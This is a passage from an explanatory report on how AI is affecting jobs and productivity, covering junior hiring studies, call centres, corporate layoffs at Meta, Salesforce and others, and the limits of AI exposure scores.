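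By autumn 2026 the recovery had stalled, at least at technology companies. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which tracks job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, reports that open engineering roles grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% in the past year. There were fewer in November than in March. Openings for product managers, meanwhile, were at their highest in almost four years. One possible explanation is that deciding what to build now limits product development more than writing code does, but the data don't prove that AI is the cause.

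Hiring has been weaker than the adverts suggest. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 they hired at the peak in 2022, and the number has fallen every year since. Rachitsky, who also runs a jobs board, thinks companies are finding it harder to recruit good engineers. They may also be advertising posts they are in no hurry to fill, and the advert and hiring figures cover different companies and countries.

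Hiring began to fall well before agents, so these totals can't show how much of the fall agents have caused. Raymond and Dillon point out that their method could help measure their effect, because software companies sell new AI products through existing contracts that come up for review on a fixed schedule. The agents that businesses began buying in late 2025 could therefore provide the next natural experiment.

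## Employment in other office work and in the economy as a whole

Outside programming, few datasets show which employers use AI or how much their staff produce. Most studies of the wider labour market therefore compare occupations instead of firms. They give each occupation an exposure score, which rates how much of its work AI could do or speed up, and check whether employment has grown more slowly in occupations with high scores.

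### Payroll records of millions of workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known of these studies, uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of US firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, depending on the month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, split the workers by age, and measured how employment had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

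The researchers found no widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers they started with, the more exposed occupations ended up with 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

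Experienced workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their shortfall comes to only about 1% of all the jobs in it.

The gap came from hiring. Separations fell for young workers in both exposed and less exposed occupations, so firms were not pushing out more of their existing young staff. Pay hardly changed, although the data cover only base salaries, not bonuses or shares.

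A cut in hiring usually takes years to show up in headcount, but it shows up sooner among workers aged 22 to 25 because people leave that age group after four years. Almost everyone in the group in June 2026 turned 22 after ChatGPT's release. If employers had needed only a quarter as many juniors since then, the shortfall would by now be much closer to 75% than to 19%. Even if AI caused the whole gap and the remaining young workers do everything the larger group would have done, each would be doing the work of about 1.2 people.

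The study also found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI, which may help explain why it fell. This measure comes from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether people hand a task over to AI or work on it with AI. In occupations one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over, employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower, and the effect shrank steadily with age. There was no similar fall in occupations where people mostly work alongside AI, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there.

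### Other explanations for the gap

Occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in many other ways. A review by the research institute Brookings lists pandemic hiring sprees, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as possible reasons why employment trends in these occupations have differed. It also notes that different measures of exposure give conflicting scores, and that workers in some clerical jobs with high scores use AI little.

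Interest rates are the most common rival explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and two studies that Brookings cites found that demand for workers in exposed occupations was already weakening that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Their estimate is almost unchanged when they account for this sensitivity. But their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work.

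They also argue that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But headcount keeps falling for years after a single lasting drop in hiring, so a widening gap doesn't show that the cause is getting stronger.

Hiring booms and busts in technology explain little of the gap, which is about the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. The effect of the pandemic is harder to rule out. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The remaining 17 points took relative employment well below its 2018–19 level, so a return to pre-pandemic conditions can't explain them.

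Remote work could also hurt young people, because they learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job adverts, found that remote work explains much of the link between exposure to AI and weaker hiring of juniors. It explains little in the ADP data, where accounting for it shrinks the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations only from 18 points to 15. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home. The two teams use different data and measure seniority differently, and nobody has settled which result is right.

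Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates reduces the gap the most, from 18 points to 9. Also accounting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Alternatively, AI may be best at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, in which case this comparison removes part of AI's own effect. Among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed still lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, so education can't be the whole explanation.

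The size of the gap also depends on the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP's figures with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The table shows the difference in employment growth for the youngest workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 2022 to 2024. A negative number means that employment grew more slowly in the most exposed fifth, and a positive number means that it grew faster.

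| Industries | ADP | Government survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

Part of the difference comes from a change in how the government weights its survey. The two sources agree closely on industries where most people work in offices, so the result is fairly solid for those industries. But the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for all young Americans in exposed jobs.

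*What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, concludes that something other than AI probably caused the initial fall in junior hiring in 2022, when AI models could do little. It notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added more controls, the decline became notable only in 2024. By then the models were much better and more firms were using them, so AI is a more plausible cause of that decline.

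### Evidence from other surveys and countries

In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found a similar but smaller change in the monthly household survey that Crane and Soto used to count coders. The share of employed 20- to 24-year-olds working in the third of jobs most exposed to AI fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. The share fell because fewer young people went straight into these jobs from outside the workforce, for example from university, and not because of layoffs or because unemployed people took longer to find work.

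Unemployment figures can easily miss this. The survey records unemployed people under their last occupation, so a computer science graduate who has only ever worked in a café counts as an unemployed café worker. This may be one reason SIEPR finds that unemployment since 2022 has risen no faster in the most exposed occupations (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed (0.85). The missing young workers are also too few to change the national rate much. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that they would add only 0.1 percentage points even if all of them were unemployed.

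*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among 21- to 29-year-olds. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office jobs fell by 28% and that jobs people can do remotely are also the easiest to automate. That overlap makes it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work in France too.

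In France, fewer people also left their jobs, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively was not clearly different from employment at other firms. A firm can therefore hire fewer people without shrinking. If 20 people a year normally leave a team of 100 and only 14 leave now, the team can hire 30% fewer people and stay the same size. In that case, hiring fell because fewer people left rather than because each worker produced more.

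French hiring fell more in exposed occupations, which implies that it also fell in others and suggests that the labour market was weak for newcomers in general. A similar slowdown in the United States would affect young people most, since they depend on new openings, but it would not explain why those in exposed occupations did worse than other young people.

Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Denmark links workers to their employers and compares them by whether they have adopted AI. SIEPR reports that AI changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. This is partly consistent with the American results, because experienced US workers in exposed jobs have not lost ground either. A study of people who already have jobs is also better at detecting changes in their hours and pay than at finding young people who were not hired.

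The employment figures are even more favourable when firms that adopt AI are compared with other firms. SIEPR cites a study in which employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI, mainly at those that spent the most on it per employee. But growing firms may have more money to spend on AI, the same problem that made comparisons of companies with and without GitHub Copilot misleading. In a US Census Bureau survey, only 5% of firms reported any effect of AI on their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

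The results differ mainly because the studies cover different groups of workers. Studies that compare young workers across occupations usually find a decline in employment in jobs exposed to AI, while studies of all workers or whole firms usually find little change. Both findings can be true if employers have hired fewer junior workers but kept nearly all their existing staff.

### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

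A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US compares white-collar employment with its own past instead of with other occupations. It projects the 2005–2019 trend forward to the present. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the trend implies about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but the United States has 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

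The estimate depends on the assumption that growth would have continued at its old rate. The report says that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the shortfall.

The fall also seems to conflict with the ADP data, in which employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 4%. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues include only firms that stayed in the sample throughout, and employment at those firms has grown faster than in the country as a whole. They also group jobs by exposure, not by whether they are white-collar.

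Whatever its cause, the shortfall is small compared with a fourfold gain. It is 4.5% of the 33.4 million white-collar jobs that the trend implies. If the current workers produce as much as 33.4 million would have, each does the work of 1.05 people. They may well produce more, because Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) reports that output kept growing in finance, information and professional services while employment there fell. It lists AI as one of several causes, along with the correction of earlier overhiring and other efforts to streamline work.

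### Call centres

Customer support is the clearest case outside programming, because the work is largely conversations and chatbots can handle some of them without a person. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that by October 2026 the number of call centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no year-on-year falls since 2009.

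The timing fits AI as a cause better for call centres than for programmers. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in step with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT came out. It then stalled or declined while other white-collar employment kept growing. A general slowdown in office hiring would have affected both, so the cause is probably specific to call centres. AI is the obvious candidate, although companies could also have moved customers to websites and apps that don't use it.

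The fall that Revelio Labs measured is still modest. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped support agents resolve 15% more issues per hour. With a fixed number of issues, a company would need 13% fewer agents, more than twice the fall that Revelio Labs measured. Either many call centres have gained less, or they now handle more calls. The chief executive of TaskUs, which runs call centres for other companies, expects AI agents to cut the cost of support by 25–50%. If wages were the only cost, even a 50% cut would mean one worker doing the job of two.

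Meanwhile, the industry's employment in the Philippines, one of its main centres, nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Most of that period was before ChatGPT, but the sector was still growing in August 2026, according to Sellers (2026) in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

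Revelio Labs finds that call centre employment is shrinking worldwide. Relocation fits that decline and the growth in the Philippines better than Jevons' paradox, which some economists see here but which would imply growth worldwide. The decline began in high-income countries, and economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when AI helps people work across languages. If an American company replaces 100 local agents with 80 in Manila, worldwide employment falls by 20 even though the Philippines gains 80 jobs. However, the Philippine and worldwide figures may be based on different definitions of the industry, so they don't prove that jobs moved.

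In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who changed jobs went into technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. AI can therefore make some office workers poorer without reducing a country's total white-collar employment.

### Why national productivity figures can miss large gains

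If AI greatly raised what workers produce, output per hour should eventually rise across the whole economy. US output per hour has grown by an average of about 2% a year over the long run. SIEPR cautions that any boost from AI may not be visible in the national figures yet.

A large gain in one occupation can be hard to detect in national productivity growth. When ChatGPT came out, about 5.8 million of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States were coders. Suppose each coder began to do the job of four, and the country needed no more code than before. About 4.4 million people could then do other work. If they produced as much there as the average worker, national output would rise by 2.7%. Spread over three years, this would add 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which often varies by that much from one year to the next without new technology.

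Researchers have measured smaller gains. In Chen and Stratton's data, finished work per engineer could have risen at most 1.3-fold at firms that adopted agents. A gain of that size for every coder would add 0.8% to national output, or less than 0.3 percentage points a year over three years, which is too little to detect in the national figures.

Many firms have also not yet seen productivity gains from AI. A survey by the Banque de France in early 2026 found that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but Genre and Parpais (2026) report that only 31% of those users, or about one firm in five overall, had seen any gain in productivity. Early adopters may even look less productive for a while, because the hours they spend training staff and reorganising count as an input before they produce anything to sell. SIEPR points to personal computers, which companies bought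 in large numbers in the 1980s but which did not clearly raise national productivity until the late 1990s.

Fourfold gains across all office work would be much easier to see in national statistics. If the 31.9 million white-collar workers in the Burning Glass count each did the job of four, 24 million of them could do other work. By the same calculation, national output would rise by about 15%, or almost 5% a year over three years. That is more than twice the usual growth in output per hour from all causes, and Cunningham and Whitfill describe recent growth as modest. Some workers may have used the time they saved to work less hard instead of producing more, which these figures would not show. But measured by the output that businesses sell, a fourfold gain has not spread beyond a small part of the workforce.

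## Companies that cut staff, or planned to, because of AI

Several companies have cut jobs, or planned to, because they believed fewer people could do the same work with AI. These cases test that belief directly, because a company that cuts too deeply will struggle to keep up with its work. But they are evidence about AI only if AI was the reason for the cuts, and companies often have other reasons.

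### Meta's plan to shrink teams by up to 60%

In January 2026, Meta's leaders drew up a plan called Project OT (Organisation Transformation). AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of staff would supervise the agents. That same month, Zuckerberg told investors that one talented person could do a big team's project. Katie Paul of Reuters revealed the plan on 26 August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), using internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. Executives had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, with one round of cuts in May and another in November.

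Meta confirmed the two rounds and the 60% figure, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* (2026). The company said the figure applied only to scenarios for certain teams, and that it never intended to cut 60% of the whole company. The scenarios also allowed for moving people to other work instead of dismissing them.

To maintain its output, a team that loses 60% of its members needs each person who stays to produce 2.5 times as much. Meta's finance chief had just reported an 80% gain over a year for the heaviest users of AI coding tools. Even if everyone on a team matched those users, and all the gain went into finished work, the team could shrink by only 44%. The 60% scenario made sense only if Meta expected agents to improve quickly or was willing to drop some of the work.

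An internal playbook proposed replacing product teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people. This doesn't necessarily mean one worker would do the job of four, because a team of 20 could split into four pods of five. According to TechSpot, the idea grew out of a pilot in which five pods, each with two or three engineers and a designer, built prototypes in four-week sprints. The pilot doesn't show that a pod can replace a whole team, because a prototype needs much more work before billions of people can use it.

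On the night of 19 May, hours before Meta's first round of layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. Meta laid off about 8,000 people the next day, roughly 10% of its staff. In the same week it moved about 7,000 others into AI roles, where some wrote software problems for training AI models.

Code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features rose only 36%, according to internal figures reported in Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. If AI caused the whole 36% rise and Meta wanted no more features than before, it could do that work with about 26% fewer people.

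The two figures measure different kinds of change, so they don't show what share of the extra code was useful. Much work on internal platforms never reaches users directly, but can make later products faster to build or cheaper to run. Features also vary in size. Still, the GitHub study found a similar pattern, with code growing far more than releases.

Major technical and security incidents at Meta rose 40%, and the time staff spent resolving them rose 70%. If engineers used to spend 10% of their time on incidents, they would now spend 17%, using up some of the time AI saves. Infrastructure teams had warned of reliability problems as early as March, and an internal post in April blamed poorly supervised agents for large-scale disruptions. Meta declined to comment on these figures.

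Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, reports that teams that lost 30–40% of their members to layoffs and transfers struggled with their workload. To keep up, each remaining person would have needed to produce about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much. But some of these teams had lost engineers who knew things nobody else did, so losing the same number of carefully chosen people might have done less damage.

Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg cancelled the second round. Weak results from agents may be one reason, but many employees were also in open revolt, and some investors were questioning what Meta's AI spending had achieved. Favourable sentiment in Meta's staff survey had dropped from 74% to 55%. In July, Zuckerberg told employees that agent development "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", but predicted benefits within three to six months. In September, Meta asked some staff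 in its Applied AI division to become managers again, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026).

The cost of AI also contributed to the layoffs. Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) reported in April that Meta wanted to become more efficient and offset its heavy spending on AI. TechSpot adds that Meta planned to use some of the savings to pay top AI engineers. A company can cut jobs for these reasons even if AI does none of the laid-off employees' work.

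However, the savings would cover only a small part of the spending. If each of the 8,000 employees cost $500,000 annually, Meta would save $4 billion a year. It expects to invest $135–145 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

*Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta had 66,775 employees on 30 September, 15% fewer than a year earlier, and that its quarterly revenue had grown by 26%. Revenue per employee therefore rose by about 48%, but this is a poor measure of what AI added to each person's work. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, which can grow without more work from staff, and revenue per employee would have risen by 26% if staff numbers had not changed. Cutting people who work on future products also has little immediate effect on sales.

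### Block, Snap and Intuit

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examined several other layoffs that companies or the press had linked to AI and found a different explanation in every case.

In February 2026, the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made "smaller and flatter teams" possible and pointed to improvements in AI models in late 2025. But Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who turned down a 75% pay rise to stay reported "very limited gains in productivity".

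One employee's account can't show how much AI helped across the company. A company can also be overstaffed and still benefit from AI. Suppose a company has 100 employees but could do the same work with 75, even without AI. It adopts AI, cuts its staff to 60 and produces as much as before. Output per worker rises by a factor of 1.67 (100 ÷ 60), of which removing surplus staff accounts for a factor of 1.33 (100 ÷ 75) and AI for a factor of 1.25 (75 ÷ 60).

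Snap, the maker of Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Chief executive Evan Spiegel cited AI as the main reason and said it generated 65% of the company's new code. An activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017.

About 150 of Snap's cuts were in its augmented reality division and covered many kinds of job. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that layoffs driven by AI would have fallen on programmers and other jobs exposed to AI across the company. This is good evidence that AI didn't drive the layoffs, but not proof, because a company that needs fewer programmers could close a weak project and move its programmers elsewhere in the company. The 65% figure also doesn't show how many people Snap can do without, since writing code is only part of a programmer's job.

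Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press linked the cuts to the deals, but Intuit's chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI". The company was removing layers of management and jobs that mainly involved coordination.

AI can also lead to layoffs without making the remaining employees more productive. Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, laid off workers after people began asking chatbots instead. Demand for what these companies sold had fallen, so the remaining employees didn't have to do the work of those who left. Companies that sell AI, such as IBM and SAP, may also cut jobs in older parts of the business to hire more people in the part that is growing.

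### Salesforce's support staff

The strongest evidence for AI replacing workers comes from Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. In August 2025, chief executive Marc Benioff said the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 after AI agents started answering customers, according to CFO Dive. By then, the agents had handled more than 1.4 million requests on Salesforce's help site.

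Several details support Benioff's explanation. The cuts came after the agents were in use and affected people who did the same kind of work. A spokesperson's account is also plausible: fewer cases reached staff, so Salesforce stopped refilling support jobs when people left. It moved hundreds of others into sales, professional services and similar work.

The number of requests is also large enough to make the claim plausible. It comes to 350 for each of the 4,000 jobs, or about two per working day if the agents handled them over the nine months Benioff was describing. That could be a full workload for an engineer who solves difficult technical problems, but not for someone who answers simple questions. Some customers may also have asked the agents about things they would otherwise have looked up themselves, and those requests would not have replaced any employee's work.

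Leaving vacancies unfilled and transferring a few hundred people would not normally remove 4,000 jobs in nine months. If 2% of the support staff left each month and Salesforce replaced none of them, it would lose about 1,500 in that time. The rest of the drop would require faster departures, layoffs, many more transfers or a longer period. Salesforce also sells the AI agents it credits for the cut, so it benefits from presenting them as a success.

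Even if AI caused the whole reduction, it was smaller than a fourfold gain in output per worker would allow. The table shows how much more each remaining worker would have to produce with AI to keep total output the same.

| Case | Cut in staff | Output per remaining worker, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's May layoffs | 10% | 1.1 |
| Meta teams that struggled | 30–40% | 1.4–1.7 |
| Salesforce support | 44% | 1.8 |
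| Meta's most drastic scenario | 60% | 2.5 |
| One worker doing the job of four | 75% | 4 |

A fourfold gain would have left Salesforce with about 2,250 support staff instead of 5,000. Keeping 5,000 implies a gain of about 1.8 times, assuming that customers needed as much help as before and got answers of the same quality. If AI agents took the easy requests, the remaining staff may be handling fewer but harder cases, so they might not feel more productive.

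### What executives and layoff notices say about AI

Executives often cut jobs before AI can do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, in which 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI. Another 39% had made small or moderate cuts for the same reason. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

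J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that when Forrester asks companies preparing AI layoffs whether they have a tested AI system ready to take over the work, nine in ten say no. Their cuts reflect what executives expect of AI and aren't evidence of what it can already do, though those expectations may turn out to be right.

Finance chiefs report much smaller effects. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 senior finance executives in the United States near the end of 2025. Half said AI would not replace any roles at their company, 44% described some replacement and 6% were unsure. After weighting the answers to represent the whole economy, the researchers estimated that AI would reduce employment in 2026 by less than 0.4%, or about 500,000 jobs. Large companies expected a fall of 0.7% on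 average, while smaller ones expected a slight rise.

The two surveys are hard to reconcile. If a fifth of companies had each cut a tenth of their staff, total employment would have fallen by 2%, but the finance chiefs reported almost no effect in 2025. The executives in the first survey may work for companies more committed to AI, and may count a cut as large when it affects only one department.

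The finance survey could understate very large cuts because executives chose from a list of ranges, and the researchers counted the largest, "more than 10%", as 15%. If one company in 100 cut three quarters of its staff and the others cut nobody, the calculated average cut would be 0.15% instead of 0.75%. The survey is therefore better evidence about typical companies than about the few where one worker might do the job of four.

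The finance chiefs also thought AI had raised productivity by more than their companies' revenue and employment figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue may take time to catch up, or that the gains are in quality. Executives may also overestimate AI's benefits, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

Companies rarely cite AI when they have to give the government a reason for a layoff. US law requires advance notice of many plant closures and mass layoffs, and in March 2025 New York added a box to its form for companies to tick if AI played a part. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked it, in a notice covering 46 workers. Those workers made up about 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 people in New York's notices over the period.

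These forms and public announcements may differ because companies gain more from mentioning AI in announcements. In another survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble. Investors may see a company that replaces staff with AI as modern and one that runs short of money as badly run. Ticking the box on a government form brings no such benefit and risks bad publicity.

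Some executives may also sincerely overestimate AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who argues that chief executives can build a quick prototype with AI but don't see the work needed to turn it into a finished product.

### Job cuts that nobody announces

Announcements and layoff notices can also understate AI's effect, because they don't count the jobs that companies leave unfilled. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies usually benefit more from AI by leaving jobs unfilled than by laying people off, since layoffs remove people whose knowledge of the business helps a company use AI well.

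Meta laid off 8,000 people and decided not to fill 6,000 open jobs. It had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025 (Meta, 2026) and about 12,000 fewer nine months later. The layoffs account for at most two thirds of that drop. The other 4,000 or so jobs were lost because more people left in other ways than Meta hired.

Companies may also avoid mentioning AI to keep staff from panicking. When reports of large layoffs at Meta appeared in March, Meta executives told senior managers to say that jobs would "evolve" because of AI. A company that expects to need fewer people has more reason to be vague if it wants its employees to help train the systems that may replace them.

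Like layoffs, unfilled jobs are hard to attribute to AI. Meta left its 6,000 positions open while it was trying to offset its spending on AI infrastructure, and a company short of money would do the same without AI. To separate these causes, researchers need to know which tasks the missing employees would have done and who, or what, does them now. Salesforce's account comes closest to providing this information, but the company has not published enough detail for outsiders to check it.

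## Predicting job losses from what AI can do

Studies of hiring and layoffs can measure only the effects of AI that employers already use. To predict future job losses, forecasters usually start from what AI can do, or may soon be able to do, and work out which jobs that puts at risk. Many rely on exposure scores, which researchers also use to group occupations by how exposed they are to AI.

### How to calculate an exposure score

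*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the most widely used scores. It is based on the 19,265 tasks that the O\*NET catalogue lists for about 1,000 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise.

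The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with the tasks that O\*NET calls "core" counting double. A simplified bookkeeping job might look like this:

| Task | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write monthly summaries | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Record transactions | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reconcile accounts | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Settle disputes with suppliers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take cash to the bank | 1 | 0 | 0 |
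| Total | 8 | | 4 |

The score is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. If tasks that need extra software counted as 0, it would be 0.25, and if they counted as 1, it would be 0.75. Based on the human ratings, 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed under the strictest scoring, but up to 49% have at least half exposed under the broadest.

The score doesn't account for how long each task takes, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that AI can do half of the job. Suppose AI exactly halves the time for the three exposed tasks. If they fill 80% of the bookkeeper's week, the uplift is 1.67, but if they fill 40%, it is only 1.25. An occupation gets the highest possible score of 1 if AI can at least halve the time for each of its tasks, so even a high score is not evidence that one worker can do the job of four.

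### What the score leaves out

Averaging treats tasks as separate, but a bookkeeper may not be able to reconcile an account until someone has settled a dispute with the supplier. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks have to wait for others and that a task list may miss skills a job requires. They write that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if such lists don't represent how people work.

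Raters also have to guess how long it takes to check AI's work. Radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that even an AI system that is more reliable on average than a radiologist will make some mistakes a person would not. Radiologists therefore have to check each of its decisions. If reading a scan takes 10 minutes and checking an instant AI reading takes 8, the radiologist works only 1.25 times as fast with AI.

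Task lists don't include responsibility for errors. Economist Gad Levanon points out that accountability belongs to a position and is not a task. A records clerk and an operations manager can therefore get similar scores, even though a company that automates the manager's reports still needs someone to answer for the results.

Exposure scores also leave out demand and adoption. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the scores measure whether automating a task is feasible and ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether and how fast it happens. Eloundou and colleagues make no prediction about timing, and their score doesn't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.

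Levanon compared two widely used scores of exposure to AI with changes in employment across 29 groups of white-collar occupations between 2023 and 2025, after adjusting for how each group's industries were doing. If high exposure led to job losses, the correlation would be clearly negative. It was +0.05 for the score by Eloundou and colleagues, which is practically no relationship, and +0.28 for an older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans.

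This is a weak test of whether AI affects jobs, because it covers only 29 groups and includes little data from 2025. Totals for a whole occupation can also hide a fall in junior hiring, such as the one in the ADP payroll records. But the result suggests that ranking occupations by exposure is a poor way to predict which will shrink first.

Levanon thinks a better guide to job losses is how fully an employer can reduce a job to steps that someone can specify and check. Customer service jobs, for example, grew by 3.2% a year in 2015–19 but fell by 4.2% a year in 2023–25, while employment of engineers and operations managers grew faster than before. Levanon chose this explanation after seeing the data, so it needs a test on new data. One test is Levanon's prediction that the numbers of claims adjusters, cost estimators, and compensation and benefits specialists, which are still growing or roughly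 flat, will start to decline within two to three years.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The best-known forecast of this kind, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), is older than today's language models. It concluded that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne, together with machine learning researchers, chose 70 occupations they felt confident about and marked each one 1 if computers could do all its tasks and 0 if not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these marks from nine O\*NET ratings, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion a job requires, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated.

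That probability estimates how likely it is that computers could do an occupation, judging by its resemblance to the 70 examples, not how likely its jobs are to disappear. The model's estimates sometimes overrode the experts' labels. The experts had marked waiters as safe, for example, but the model gave waiters a probability of 0.94. ITIF (2017), a technology policy think tank, objects that Frey and Osborne did not assess every occupation individually and counted any with a probability above 0.7 as at risk. The 47% therefore includes all carpenters, at 0.72, but no housekeeping cleaners, at 0.69.

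Accounting is the usual example of the forecast's failure. The National Academies say that employment in accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation services grew by 19% in seven years, although Frey and Osborne had put the probability of automation at 97% or more. Frey and Osborne's original list gives 99% for tax preparers, 98% for bookkeeping clerks and 97% for payroll clerks, but 94% for accountants and auditors.

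More importantly, the probabilities apply to occupations, while the growth figure appears to cover only firms that sell these services. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, only 14% of these clerks work in professional services, the broader sector that includes accounting firms. Most keep the books for builders, shops, hospitals and other businesses.

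The number of bookkeeping clerks fell by 11%, from about 1.73 million in 2016 to 1.53 million in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a further 6% fall by 2035 because software lets fewer people do the same work. In its profile of accountants and auditors, it expects their number to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034. Frey and Osborne were right about the direction for bookkeepers, but the decline has been slow. If the remaining clerks do all the work that was done in 2016, each does the job of about 1.1 people.

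A 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics article followed 27 occupations that writers on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk. The table compares employment changes in nine of them with Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation.

| Occupation | Probability | Change in jobs, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% |
| Tax preparers | 0.99 | −10% |
| Loan officers | 0.98 | −4% |
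| Cashiers | 0.97 | +3% |
| Paralegals | 0.94 | +14% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | +9% |
| Personal financial advisers | 0.58 | +30% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +32% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | −41% |

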